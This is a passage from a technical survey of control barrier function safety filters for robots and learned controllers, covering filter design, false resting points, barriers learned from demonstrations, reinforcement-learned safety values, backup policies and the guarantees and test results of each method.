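Each row of A is −nᵀ for one active wall, and b holds the corresponding values nᵀf + γh. (The printed version omits the first transpose.) A wall counts as active if the proposed velocity breaks its barrier condition. This shortcut can fail at a sharp corner, because the correction for one wall may push the hand through another. For example, the walls x₁ ≤ 0 and 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ ≥ 0 meet at (0, 0) at an angle of 37°. If the hand is in that corner and the proposed velocity is (1, 1), only the first wall is active. The formula returns (0, 1), which takes the hand through the second wall, whereas the full quadratic program would stop the hand. The paper's invariance proof applies to the full program, so an implementation of the formula has to check every wall again after the correction.

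### Simulations and a real arm

In simulation, the filter kept three kinds of motion inside the walls: a SEDS motion, an unstable motion that diverges from the origin, and a motion that settles into a circular orbit. The SEDS motion reached its goal from every starting point shown. The third motion still settled into an orbit with one arrangement of walls but not with another.

Saveriano and Lee compared the formula with a general numerical solver that computes the smallest correction keeping the next position inside the walls. Both worked when the hand started inside, but the formula took 0.2 milliseconds per step and the solver about 10. The arm in their experiment needs a new command every 2 milliseconds, so only the formula was fast enough. Part of the gap comes from the choice of solver, since a specialised one would handle such a small problem much faster. When the hand started outside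 the walls, the solver moved it inside in a single step at high speed, while the formula brought it back smoothly.

They also tested a reciprocal barrier function, which grows without limit at the wall instead of falling to zero. It worked equally well when the motion started inside the wall, but it was undefined outside, and motions that started there diverged. This matters on a real robot because noise or imperfect tracking can put the hand slightly beyond a wall.

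The physical experiment used a KUKA LWR IV+, an arm that senses external forces at its joints. The hand moved back and forth between two goals, following a SEDS motion in the horizontal plane. When a person took hold of the arm, it yielded and the computer recorded its position. The motion resumed from where the person let go. The person added some walls and deleted others, and the resumed motion stayed within the remaining walls. The paper doesn't report the number of trials or any measure of how accurately the walls matched the intended boundary.

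The guarantee covers only the planned path. The planner starts from the hand's measured position and sends the arm a path to track, without using later measurements. If the arm overshoots the path near a wall, the hand can cross the wall. The walls also do not restrict the elbow. Feeding the measured position back into the planner would not solve the overshoot problem, because the filter does not account for the arm's dynamics. Saveriano and Lee left adding those dynamics to future work.

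### Does the hand still reach its goal?

According to Saveriano and Lee, the filtered motion still converges if the goal lies within the walls. Their reasoning is that the hand slides along a wall until the velocity field points inwards again. This is not true of every stable motion. Consider

dx₁/dt = −3x₁ + 4x₂,  dx₂/dt = −2x₁ + x₂.

The eigenvalues are −1 ± 2i, so without walls every path spirals into the origin. Adding the walls x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 3 leaves the origin well inside. But at the corner (1, 3) the velocity is (9, 1), which points out through both walls, so the filter removes both components and the hand stays in the corner forever.

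Many other starting points also lead to the corner. On the wall x₁ = 1, the hand slides up if x₂ is above 2 and down if it is below. With γ = 10, a hand that starts at (0.5, 2.5) ends up in the corner, while one that starts at (0.5, 1) reaches the origin. Even a single wall can prevent convergence, because without the second wall, a hand on the first wall above x₂ = 2 slides up it forever, faster and faster.

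A SEDS motion cannot get stuck like this. At a false resting point the filter cancels the whole velocity. The hand must be touching every wall that contributes, since the condition dh/dt = −γh with dh/dt = 0 gives h = 0. The filter can only push inwards from these walls, so the velocity it cancels must have the form

f = −(λ₁n₁ + λ₂n₂ + …), with every λ ≥ 0.

The goal is on the permitted side of each wall, so nᵢᵀ(x* − x) ≥ 0. Therefore

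(x − x*)ᵀf = λ₁n₁ᵀ(x* − x) + λ₂n₂ᵀ(x* − x) + … ≥ 0.

But a SEDS velocity always makes this product negative, so no such point exists. In the counterexample the product at the corner is 1 · 9 + 3 · 1 = 12, so the hand was moving away from the goal when it got stuck.

This argument rules out false resting points but not endless loops. For a single wall, a large enough γ rules out loops too. Suppose γ times the goal's distance from the wall is at least the highest speed at which the motion approaches the wall. The filter then acts only when the hand is nearer to the wall than the goal is, so its push also brings the hand closer to the goal. With the goal 0.8 from the wall and γ = 10, this condition holds for approach speeds up to 8.

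The convergence claim is therefore justified for the motions Saveriano and Lee tested on the arm, but not for the more flexible ones they also hoped to filter, because a motion that moves away from its goal to reproduce a complicated demonstration can get stuck in a corner.

### Obstacles and false resting points

Flat walls can only enclose a convex region, so they cannot exclude only an obstacle in the middle of the workspace. A wall along one side of the obstacle also forbids everything else behind the wall, which may include the goal or the starting position. Saveriano and Lee suggest using curved barrier functions instead, but the argument that rules out false resting points does not apply to them.

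With the goal at (0, 0) and a round obstacle of radius 1 centred at (2, 0), the motion f = (−x₁, −6x₂) always brings the hand closer to the goal, as in SEDS. At (3, 0), on the far side of the obstacle, the velocity is (−3, 0), which points straight into the obstacle, so the filter stops the hand. After a small nudge, the strong pull towards the line x₂ = 0 brings the hand back to this point. Any hand that touches the obstacle less than 66° around the circle from this point slides to it and gets stuck. With the simpler motion f = −x, only a hand that approaches exactly head-on gets stuck.

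*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows when such traps occur. For a single smooth barrier function and a planner that can choose any velocity, the false resting points are exactly the places on the boundary where the unfiltered velocity points straight out of the permitted set. Changing γ or using a different formula for the same boundary does not move them.

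Suppose every false resting point around a single obstacle in the plane is either stable or a saddle, which the hand approaches only from special directions. Then there is always one more saddle than stable points, so there is at least one false resting point. The example has one stable point, at (3, 0), and two saddles, 66° to either side. Stable false resting points can also occur in convex sets. In three dimensions, Mestres and colleagues use the same numbers with a slight rotation about the axis and find a path that circles on the obstacle's surface forever.

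At least one false resting point is unavoidable, so the best a designer can do is ensure that none is stable. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, do this by training. They simulate the filtered motion from many starting points, measure how far from the goal it stays, and then adjust the unfiltered controller, γ and the weights that the filter gives to corrections in different directions. Each update keeps the unfiltered controller stable. In a round workspace without obstacles, training removed both false resting points, one of which had been stable. In a rectangular workspace with five elliptical obstacles, it made three stable points unstable, and every simulated path then reached the goal.

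These tests used a point moving in a plane under a linear controller. The remedy has a drawback for taught movements that it did not have in these tests, because changing the unfiltered motion also changes the shape the person demonstrated.

### Inferring the boundary from safe behaviour

Tracing a wall by hand is practical for a robot arm but not for an aircraft. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) learn a control barrier function from an expert who operates the machine safely. They assume that the dynamics are known and control-affine, and that the demonstrations record both states and inputs.

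They criticise Saveriano and Lee for not proving that the learned barrier function satisfies the barrier condition. This objection is minor for hand velocities, because the planner can enforce any flat wall, but serious for a car or an aircraft, where a boundary that looks reasonable may require harder braking than the vehicle can produce.

Robey and colleagues draw a ball of radius r around every recorded state. The union of the balls is the region where they trust the data, and a thin layer around it counts as unsafe. An optimiser then looks for the smoothest function h that meets three requirements:

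- At recorded states far enough from the layer, h is at least a positive constant.
- At sampled points in the layer, h is at most a negative constant.
- At every recorded state, the expert's own input satisfies the barrier condition with a margin c.

The third requirement uses the recordings to show that a suitable input exists. The steepness argument that Wang and colleagues use for grids then covers the states in between. The expert's input works throughout the ball if r ≤ c/L, where L is the most that dh/dt + γh can change per unit of distance. Similarly, h is negative everywhere in the layer if the sampled points there are close enough together. Together, these conditions guarantee that h is a control barrier function in the region covered by the data.

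They checked every condition on a system with two state variables. The recorded states were at most 0.0167 from the points they had to cover and the margin c was 0.01, so L could be at most 0.6. The certified set was a ring with an inner radius of about 0.23 and an outer radius of 0.40. The actual constraints were only x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, so the ring covered a tiny part of the acceptable region. It excluded even the centre, because the expert had not gone there. Robey and colleagues can drop the artificial unsafe points in such a hole, since a system that starts there has to cross the certified ring before it can reach an unsafe state.

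The method also needs dense data, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for a grid. Robey and colleagues also tried the method on two simulated aircraft with six state variables in total, using recordings of people steering them in a browser game. They point out that experts visit only a small part of the state space, which reduces the number of points needed. But the data should also show how to move away from danger, which a careful expert may rarely have to do.

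### What the expert avoided

A state the expert never visited may be unsafe, or the expert may have had no reason to go there. To tell these cases apart, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use a reference controller that performs the task without regard to safety. If the reference controller would drive through a region that every expert goes around, the region is probably dangerous.

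Their algorithm simulates the reference controller with a filter applied to its actions, then trains a classifier to distinguish the simulated states from those the experts visit. It treats states that appear only in simulation as suspect, and the filter learns to avoid them. After several rounds, the classifier labels a new set of simulated states, and a neural network learns a barrier function from the labels.

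Ideally, the classifier identifies both the forbidden states and the states from which reaching one is unavoidable. A good driver is never 6 m from a wall at 10 m/s, because a crash is then certain, so the classifier can learn that this state is unsafe even though the car has not yet hit anything. Yang and Sibai draw on an earlier proof that an ideal version of the method recovers the complement of the largest controlled-invariant set, though a trained network only approximates this complement.

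They compared their barrier with a later version of Robey and colleagues' method and with a barrier trained on the correct labels. The table gives average rates of collisions and of reaching the goal:

| Simulated task | Barrier around expert states: collisions / success | Inverse constraint learning: collisions / success | Correct labels: collisions / success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% / 9.8% | 0% / 80.6% | 0% / 86.2% |
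| Pendulum | 5.0% / 95.0% | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% |
| Car at fixed speed | 69.3% / 6.4% | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 75.0% / 0% | 17.1% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 98.0% |

On the first three tasks, the demonstrations were almost as useful as correct labels. The quadrotor collided far more often, partly because training used a shortcut, trying a coarse grid of inputs instead of retraining the barrier in every round. Without the shortcut, the collision rate fell to 9.3%, still about six times the rate with correct labels. The paper does not prove that the network satisfies the barrier condition.

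The experiments also suit the method unusually well. The experts were computer programs, most of which ran the reference controller with a valid or previously trained barrier filter correcting its output. These experts left the reference path only for safety. A human expert might deviate from the path out of habit, and the algorithm would then label a harmless region as unsafe.

### Changing the motion instead of filtering it

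A filter corrects the velocity at each moment without looking ahead, so it can lead the hand into a trap. The alternative is to change the motion before the robot starts. *Constrained Dynamic Movement Primitives for Safe Learning of Motor Skills* (Shaw, Jha and colleagues, 2022) does this by adjusting the weights of the learned push F. An optimiser looks for the smallest change that makes the whole path satisfy the barrier condition, with h given by the distance to the known obstacles. The designer can also limit how far the new path departs from the demonstrated one.

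The optimiser takes the whole path into account, so it found a way to the goal in a test where an older method, which pushes the hand away from obstacles as it moves, got stuck. Physical arms using the optimiser carried blocks over a wall and chess pieces around obstacles that were not there during the demonstration.

However, the optimiser checks the barrier condition only at selected moments. One path cut through an obstacle between two checks when there were 10 of them, but avoided it when there were 50, though more checks take longer to compute. The result also covers only one path from one starting position, so a push that moves the hand off that path requires a new calculation.

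Other researchers build the barrier into the velocity field while fitting the field to the demonstrations, so that the barrier covers a whole region. *Dynamical system learning using extreme learning machines* (Salehi, 2021) uses a simple kind of neural network and a reciprocal barrier function. *Learning Barrier-Certified Polynomial Dynamical Systems for Obstacle Avoidance with Robots* (Schonger, Kussaba and colleagues, 2024) uses polynomials, for which a solver can prove the barrier conditions algebraically.

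In *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025) train three neural networks together. One gives the velocity, another is a Lyapunov function that should decrease along every path, and the third is a barrier function that should keep the motion away from obstacles. The algorithm searches for states that violate the Lyapunov or barrier conditions, adds them to the training data and repeats until a large random sample contains none. A valid Lyapunov function rules out resting points other than the goal, where the robot could get stuck.

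The researchers tested both methods on eight handwriting shapes with five demonstrations each. The networks produced safe motions even for two shapes whose demonstrations ran through an obstacle, while the polynomial method found no satisfactory motion for those two. On the other six, the networks followed the demonstrated velocities more closely than the polynomial method for four shapes and less closely for two, including the letter N, where their error was about four times as large. The researchers also ran learned motions on a Franka Emika Panda arm.

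The networks' certificate is weaker than the polynomial method's. Conformal prediction shows with at least 99% confidence that at least 99% of states drawn at random from the workspace satisfy all the conditions. This guarantee applies to individual states rather than whole paths. The workspace is a square with sides of length 2, so the remaining 1% could be a strip 2 long and 0.02 wide, and many paths could cross it if it lay along an obstacle. The networks also guarantee convergence only from an unknown region around the goal, whereas the polynomial method guarantees it from everywhere. Both methods assume stationary obstacles.

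### A Gaussian process for the surroundings

A Gaussian process can also model an unknown boundary instead of unknown dynamics. *Distance-Certified Safe Control in Unknown Environments via Spatio-Temporal Composition of Gaussian Processes* (Zarabini, Di Gregorio and Notarstefano, 2026) builds a barrier function from camera scans of obstacles, without using demonstrations.

Each scan gives a set of points on the obstacles' surfaces. The Gaussian process starts from the value 1 everywhere and receives the measurement −1 at each of these points. With a single noise-free point p₁, its mean at position p is

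1 − 2 exp(−|p − p₁|²/(2ℓ²)),

where ℓ is the length scale. This is negative near the point, positive far away and zero at a distance of 1.18ℓ. The designer can therefore place the zero line at any desired distance by choosing ℓ. With many points, a weighted average in which the nearest points dominate keeps the barrier smooth. The kernel is built so that the matrix K is diagonal, which avoids the usual costly inversion.

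The simulated robot must keep a reference point just ahead of its centre at least 0.45 m from every obstacle. The method adds 0.16 m because an obstacle may move at up to 0.19 m/s during the 0.84 seconds a scan remains in use. It also adds 0.28 m for the gaps between scanned points and about 0.01 m for the averaging. The zero line for a single point is therefore 0.90 m from that point, twice the required distance.

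Unlike the margins for unknown dynamics, this one does not use the standard deviation. The guarantee is geometric rather than probabilistic, and it holds if the camera sees every part of the boundary to within 0.28 m and no obstacle exceeds the assumed speed. The proof also assumes that the filter always has a solution. In the simulations, the robot kept its distance from fixed and moving obstacles for all three values of γ tested, but it relied on an ideal overhead camera with nothing hidden from view. A camera on the robot would miss the far side of every obstacle.

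The extra distance also closes passages that are wide enough for the robot. The robot is 0.3 m across and needs 0.15 m of clearance on each side, so it could pass through a 0.6 m gap, but the certified set contains no path through a gap narrower than 1.2 m, even between stationary obstacles. The theorem does not guarantee that the robot reaches its target, and because the permitted region around obstacles is not convex, the robot may still come to rest somewhere else.

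## Using reinforcement learning to find a larger invariant set

Cheng and colleagues assumed in 2019 that the designer can supply a set in which the machine can stay, but the range they permitted their pendulum was not such a set. Wang and colleagues enlarge a set of this kind by collecting data about the dynamics, but the shape they chose for it still limited their quadrotor's speed once the model was accurate. Reinforcement learning can search for the set itself. One way is to learn how close to danger the machine will come under the best possible control. Another is to learn a backup policy and certify every state from which that policy reaches, in time, a small set already proven safe.

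### The safety value function

Let c(x) be a function that is zero or positive exactly on the constraint set. For the car driving at a wall, c is the distance d. The safety value of a state is the smallest c the machine will ever reach from there if the controller does all it can to keep c large:

V(x) = max over controllers of [ min over t ≥ 0 of c(x(t)) ].

The value V(x) depends only on the worst moment of a trajectory, rather than on the sum of rewards used in ordinary reinforcement learning. Some controller can keep the machine within the constraints forever from state x exactly when V(x) ≥ 0, so these states form the largest controlled-invariant set.

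No controller keeps the car further from the wall than full braking does, so the car's safety value is the barrier function from the first section, V = d − v²/(2a). V is zero on the stopping-distance curve, which passes through 10 m at 10 m/s.

The worst moment is either now or later, which gives the Bellman equation

V(x) = min{ c(x), max over u of V(x_next) }.

At 12 m and 10 m/s, for example, the value is 2 m. After a tenth of a second of full braking, the car is 11.025 m away at 9.5 m/s, and the value is still 2 m. After a tenth of a second of coasting, the value is 1 m. The larger of these two values is 2 m, and the minimum of that and the current distance of 12 m is also 2 m, as the equation requires.

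To compare inputs without a model, a learner needs a value for each pair of state and input:

Q(x, u) = min{ c(x), max over u′ of Q(x_next, u′) }.

Q(x, u) is the worst value of c if the machine applies u for one step and the best inputs afterwards. For the car at 12 m, Q is 2 m for full braking and 1 m for coasting. A filter can then choose, from the inputs with Q(x, u) ≥ 0, the one closest to the proposed input. It needs neither f nor g while it runs. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines a class of such functions. With the sign convention used here, every state in the set must have at least one input with Q ≥ 0, and every such input must keep the next state in the set.

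No safe test is more permissive than Q ≥ 0. With this test, the car can coast until it is 10 m from the wall and must then brake fully, whereas the barrier condition with γ = 0.5 slows the car much earlier.

### Why the learner needs a discount

The learner starts with a guess for Q, computes the right-hand side of the equation from observed transitions, moves its guess towards the result and repeats. But the equation has many solutions. For example, if d can never fall below −10 m, the constant Q = −10 m is a solution, and it classifies every state as unsafe. He et al. prove that any solution that is non-negative somewhere gives a valid filter, though its safe set may be smaller than necessary, and that the true Q is the largest solution. They add a term to the training loss that pushes the network towards this largest solution.

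The equation also gives no assurance that errors shrink from one update to the next. A discount factor ρ below 1 solves both problems:

Q(x, u) = (1 − ρ)c(x) + ρ min{ c(x), max over u′ of Q(x_next, u′) }.

If two guesses differ by at most e, they differ by at most ρe after one update. The equation therefore has a single solution, and exact updates converge to it.

However, the discount makes the learned set too large, because it gives extra weight to the present, when the car has not yet hit the wall. With steps of a tenth of a second and ρ = 0.99, the zero level for a car at 10 m/s moves from 10 m to 9.3 m from the wall. A car at 9.5 m then has a positive value, although it will hit the wall at 2.2 m/s even under full braking. With ρ = 0.999, the zero level is at 9.93 m. The designer therefore has to bring ρ close to 1 or add a margin.

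### What an error in the value does to the guarantee

Suppose the learned Q is never wrong by more than 0.1 m. The input with the highest learned Q may still be 0.2 m worse than the best input, because Q may be 0.1 m too high for the chosen input and 0.1 m too low for the best one. The true value can then fall by 0.2 m at every step. In the worst case, a car that starts with 1 m to spare has none left after five steps.

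The barrier condition limits such losses because it requires h to rise back towards zero once it is negative. The further h has fallen, the more it must rise at the next step, so the errors cannot keep adding up. He and colleagues exploit this in a version that learns from an expert. They assume an expert controller that, from some set of starting states, respects the constraints and reaches a known safe region within a fixed number of steps. Two networks, q(x) and Q(x, u), learn to satisfy

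Q(x, expert's input) ≥ βq(x) and q(x_next) ≥ Q(x, u) for every u,

with β below 1. Together, these give the discrete barrier condition with β in place of 1 − η. If the networks miss each inequality by at most ε, a filter that accepts every input with Q ≥ −ε(1 + β)/(1 − β) always has a solution, and q never falls below −2ε/(1 − β). This is the widened set from the analysis of slack, with an error of 2ε per step. The designer tightens the constraint by the same amount, so that the widened set still lies inside the original constraint.

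For the safety value function, β is 1, so the bound becomes infinite. For this reason, and because nothing limits ε without a discount, He and colleagues exclude the version trained by reinforcement learning from their guarantee.

They tested both versions on a simulated vehicle with four state variables that must steer around four round obstacles. For the expert version, they used β = 0.1 and found ε = 0.083, which requires a tightening of 0.18, less than the 0.2 they had used. But they measured ε at the training samples. The statistical bound they use to extend it to other states needs samples that the networks were not fitted to, and it limits only the share of states with a larger error.

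The version trained by reinforcement learning covered a larger region, because the expert gets stuck from some states that are perfectly safe. It learned from a million random transitions. The comparison filter used a neural network model of the vehicle and a barrier function learned from that model. The table gives the share of runs without a violation, from 141 starting states that both methods had classed as safe:

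| Controller | No filter | Filter with a learned model | Filter with a learned Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers straight for the goal | 58% | 79% | 100% |
| Also steers away from obstacles | 82% | 81% | 100% |
| DDPG | 71% | 79% | 96% |
| DDPG with a penalty for violations | 82% | 89% | 100% |

The five failed runs behind the 96% figure all began in the learned safe set, so either the set is not invariant or the numerical solver picked an input that did not pass the test. Solving for the input took 2.2 to 2.6 milliseconds. The training data had to include violations, which He and colleagues suggest confining to a simulator.

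### A humanoid that falls the other way

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, applied a learned safety value to a humanoid with 29 joints. At this size, solving for an input at every step becomes expensive, so they train networks for that job too. A critic learns the discounted Q. A backup actor learns to propose the input with the highest Q, which supplies the maximum in the equation. A filter network receives the state and the task policy's proposal p and learns the output u that minimises

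|u − p|² + λ max{0, δ − Q(x, u)},

where δ is a margin and λ a large weight. The task policy learns from the task reward alone, with the filter as part of its environment.

This loss still has a minimum when no input is safe. The Q of the ideal output is then within D²/λ of the best achievable, where D is the largest distance between two admissible inputs. For the car, D is 10, so λ = 1,000 keeps the gap within 0.1 m. The filter can therefore limit the safety violation without a separate emergency controller.

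The first test is similar to the car example. A point with a maximum acceleration of 1 must stay within 1 of the origin, while the reward draws it to a distance of 2. Full braking gives the exact safety value, which is zero at a distance of 1 − v²/2 when the point is moving outward at speed v. From starts where safety was possible, FAITH had no violations and earned a return of −220.6, compared with −219.4 for the exact solution. After training with a quarter of the maximum λ, almost no run was safe. After training without practice runs driven by the backup actor, the safety rate averaged 84% and varied widely between training runs.

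The humanoid had to keep every part of its body out of a zone that represents a person. Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with a hand-written barrier filter that treats the robot as a point able to choose its own velocity:

| Method (4,096 runs each) | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | After a push: safe runs | After a push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
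| Point filter, most cautious | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Point filter, less cautious | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

While walking, FAITH had 2 unsafe runs and the less cautious point filter had 12, with the same return. After a push, FAITH's lead over the cautious filter is small enough that it could be due to chance. When a push was too strong, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the zone, which explains the low return. It learned to do this without a hand-written rule. The real robot did the same in demonstrations, but Zhang and colleagues report no statistics for them. They state that the controller has no formal guarantee because of the discount, the finite λ and the learning errors.

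*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses a critic network that predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay on its feet for the next H steps, rather than indefinitely. A critic with a one-second horizon would accept the car at 9 m and 10 m/s, because under full braking the unavoidable crash comes after 1.4 seconds. Critics with longer horizons catch more of these cases, but Ju and colleagues found them harder to train and sometimes too cautious.

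### Certifying a state by simulating the way back

Unlike a learned value, a learned backup policy doesn't have to be right at every state, because a simulation can check where it leads. The backup barrier function of Chen and colleagues, described in the first section, leaves the choice of policy to the designer. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train the policy instead and call their method PS2-RL.

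The designer first needs a small base set B inside the constraint set and a base controller that provably keeps the machine in B. Close to a resting point, a linear controller and a small ellipsoid will do. The backup policy uses the base controller inside B and a neural network outside it. For a time horizon T, the certified set C_T contains every state from which the backup policy

- keeps the machine within the constraints from now until time T, and
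- has it in B at time T.

The corresponding barrier function equals the lowest value of c along the simulated path or the value of the base set's barrier function at the end of the path, whichever is smaller.

For the car, let B be the set of states in which it stands still in front of the wall. If the backup policy brakes fully and T is 2 seconds, C_T contains the states with d ≥ v²/10 and forward speeds up to 10 m/s. If the policy brakes at only 2.5 m/s², the car needs a distance of v²/5 to stop, and the highest speed in the set is 5 m/s. If the policy never brakes, C_T contains only the states in B.

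C_T is invariant under the backup policy, and proving this requires no analysis of the network. If the machine starts in C_T and follows the backup policy for a moment, the rest of its original path still satisfies the constraints and ends in B. The base controller keeps the machine in B for the extra moment at the end, so the new state is also in C_T. This holds for any backup policy, and bad training only makes C_T smaller.

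The task policy may do something other than follow the backup, as long as the way back stays open. At each step the filter

1. simulates the backup policy from the current state for time T,
2. computes how each point of the simulated path would shift if the current state shifted slightly,
3. turns each point into a barrier condition on the current input, and
4. solves a quadratic program for the closest input that satisfies all of them.

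Each condition is linear in the input, and the program always has a solution because the backup policy's own input satisfies every condition and respects the actuator limits. If the machine follows the backup, the prediction for any given moment does not change, so the condition holds wherever c ≥ 0. Relative degree is not a problem either, because the current input changes the car's speed, which changes where the simulated car stops.

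The guarantee holds for the continuous motion only if the checks are close enough together, both in real time and along the simulated path. The derivation also assumes that the path varies smoothly with its starting point, and a jump between the two controllers at the edge of B can break this assumption.

### Training the backup first and the task second

In the first phase, PS2-RL trains the network to reach B. The learner earns 1 when it first arrives in B and nothing if it violates a constraint before that. A discount β makes arrival after N steps worth β^N. With β = 0.98, arrival after 20 steps is worth 0.67 and after 40 steps 0.45. The value satisfies

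Q(x, u) = 1 in B, 0 outside the constraint set, and βQ(x_next, next input) elsewhere,

which standard algorithms can learn. Rewarding speed is the right way to enlarge C_T. A state can belong to the set only if the fastest safe route to B takes no longer than T, so a policy that is fastest from everywhere gives the largest possible set for that horizon.

In the second phase, the backup policy stays frozen while SAC trains the task policy, which has the filter as its last layer. Training differentiates through the filter's quadratic program. Yun and colleagues prove that policies of this form can approximate any continuous policy that satisfies the filter's conditions. Their result concerns only what the network can represent, so it doesn't remove the flat gradients that Markgraf and colleagues found in filters of this type.

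### A lane and a loop

In both tests, the requested path leaves the constraint set. In the first, a vehicle with three state variables (sideways position, speed and heading) is meant to follow a wave that reaches 2.5 m to either side, but the lane ends at 1.8 m. Its heading may not exceed 60° from straight ahead. In the second, a quadrotor with ten state variables is meant to fly a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 m, above the 3 m ceiling. Its inputs allow fast rotations and thrust up to four times gravity.

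Learning enlarged the certified share of the vehicle's test region from 23% with a hand-designed backup to 33%. For the quadrotor, the share of relevant states from which the backup recovered rose from 60% to 84%, and near the ceiling it rose from 36% to 69%. The effect on the task was large. The table shows typical errors over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes each:

| Method | Lane: sideways error | Lane: safe episodes | Loop: position error | Loop: safe episodes |
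|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a large penalty | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| CBF-RL with its filter on | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Switch to a learned recovery policy | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL filter, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

Over whole cycles of the wave, a vehicle that followed the target perfectly inside the lane and waited at the edge when the target was outside it would still have an error of about 0.35 m, so PS2-RL's 0.53 m is close to the limit. The fairest comparison is with the hand-designed backup, since only the backup differs. CBF-RL, the method of Yang and colleagues, was at a disadvantage in the loop because its barrier condition could adjust the thrust but not the rotation, and a quadrotor must rotate to turn its thrust away from the ceiling.

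Yun and colleagues also tested the best quadrotor policy without the filter, and it crossed the ceiling in every episode, by 0.49 m on average. Adding the filter to a policy trained without it made every episode safe, but the policy trained with the filter in place had speed and attitude errors more than 40% lower. When two walls were added to the ceiling constraint, all episodes remained safe, while the number of inequalities rose from 110 to 312 and the time per decision from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds. Training the quadrotor's backup took 40 minutes on one graphics processor, and training the task policy took almost 13 hours.

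For the vehicle, a grid computation can find the largest possible invariant set, which can then be compared with the set the learned backup recovers. The learned set covered 98.18% of the safe points on a grid of 256 positions by 241 headings. This figure comes from a separately trained policy with a horizon of 3 seconds, whereas the driving test used 1 second. It also applies only to a speed of 5 m/s, the speed at the centre of the base set, where recovery should be easiest. No such comparison exists for the quadrotor, because its ten variables are far too many for a grid.

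PS2-RL's guarantee requires a known, deterministic model, and Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and real hardware to future work.

### A backup policy with an uncertain model

Goodall and Belardinelli combine a backup policy with dynamics learned by Gaussian processes. The backup policy is linear and fixed in advance, with an invariant base set around a resting point. They check the learner's action by predicting what would happen if the machine took it once and then followed the backup policy for N steps.

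Because the model is uncertain, the method predicts a distribution of future states rather than a single path. It treats the current state as normally distributed, computes the mean and covariance of the next state, approximates that state as normal too, and repeats. This yields an ellipsoid for each future step. The learner's action passes if all the ellipsoids lie within the constraints and the last one lies in the base set. Checking by random simulation instead would take about 46,000 samples per action to show a risk below 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence.

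The proof starts with the machine in the base set. Whenever an action passes the check, a new path back to that set exists, except with the small probability allowed for that step. If an action fails, the machine continues along the last path that passed. The probability of a violation over the whole run is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities allowed for each step.

The learner trains in short runs simulated with the Gaussian process model, starting from states the machine has visited. Crashes in simulation do no damage, and each run ends at its first violation. On the cart-and-pole task, the learner needed less than a tenth as much real experience as two learners without a model.

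Several premises are stronger than they look:

- The base set must be invariant under the true dynamics and all disturbances, although the dynamics are supposed to be unknown. The software that computes such sets needs a model.
- The theorem assumes an error bound for the Gaussian process with a multiplier like those discussed earlier, but that multiplier does not appear in the ellipsoids that the shield checks.
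- The true distributions must be close to normal. In the tasks with obstacles, they failed a test for skewness at every step from the twelfth to the twentieth. The deviations were small, but 5,000 samples say little about events with a probability of 1 in 10,000.
- The algorithm begins with data from random actions, which the theorem does not protect.

On nine tasks with two to four state variables, the finished controllers had no violations in five training runs each. The guaranteed probability of safety ranged from 90% to 99% across tasks. Returns were similar to those of two shields that knew the exact dynamics and ran without noise. On a task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the return was 91 with the learned model and 85 and 81 with the exact ones. Caution lowered the return on one task, in which a cart has to balance a pole while moving at a set speed. The shielded learner's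 return was 31, while a method that only limits the average number of violations had a return of 152 and was safe in 98% of episodes.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ most in what happens when training goes badly:

| | Learned safety value | PS2-RL | Backup with Gaussian processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs in advance | Data that include violations | Exact model, proven base set | Linear backup, proven base set, well-calibrated model |
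| Work at each step | Network evaluations, or an optimisation of 2 to 5 ms | Simulation and quadratic program, 0.3 to 0.8 ms | Prediction of N uncertain steps |
| Size of the set | Aims at the largest possible | Limited by the backup and T | Limited by the linear backup, N and the growing uncertainty |
| Effect of poor training | May call unsafe states safe | Smaller set, same guarantee | Poor policy: more overrides. Poor model: no guarantee |

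Goodall and Belardinelli report that the check with Gaussian processes takes 0.7 seconds at N = 5 and 6.5 seconds at N = 100, with 1,000 data points. They do not say how many actions these times cover. If each time covers only one action, the method is too slow for a cart that has to balance a pole.

The methods also differ in how they handle the sloping road from the first section, where the engineer's model omits the slope's pull. A safety value trained on that road includes the slope without anyone modelling it, but the car has to hit the wall during training to learn where the limit is. A Gaussian process can estimate the pull from ordinary driving. PS2-RL with the flat-road model would repeat the first section's mistake and certify the car as safe at 11 m and 10 m/s, when it cannot stop in time.

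A weaker backup would have excluded that state. If the simulated car brakes at only 2.5 m/s², the certified set requires 20 m of stopping distance at 10 m/s, while the real brakes can stop the car in 12.5 m on the slope. A better backup policy adds states from which the machine needs more of its braking power, so a small model error does the most harm there. A designer who enlarges the set with a learned backup therefore needs a more accurate model than one who keeps the small set. Yun and colleagues could ignore this in simulation, where the model was exact.

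## Proving that a learned barrier function is valid

PS2-RL never has to prove anything about its neural network, because a simulation checks at every step where the network leads. Most learned barrier functions come without such a check. A network learns to output h directly, from sample states at which training rewards it for satisfying the barrier condition. Until someone proves two statements about it, the result is only a candidate:

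- Every state with h ≥ 0 lies in the constraint set.
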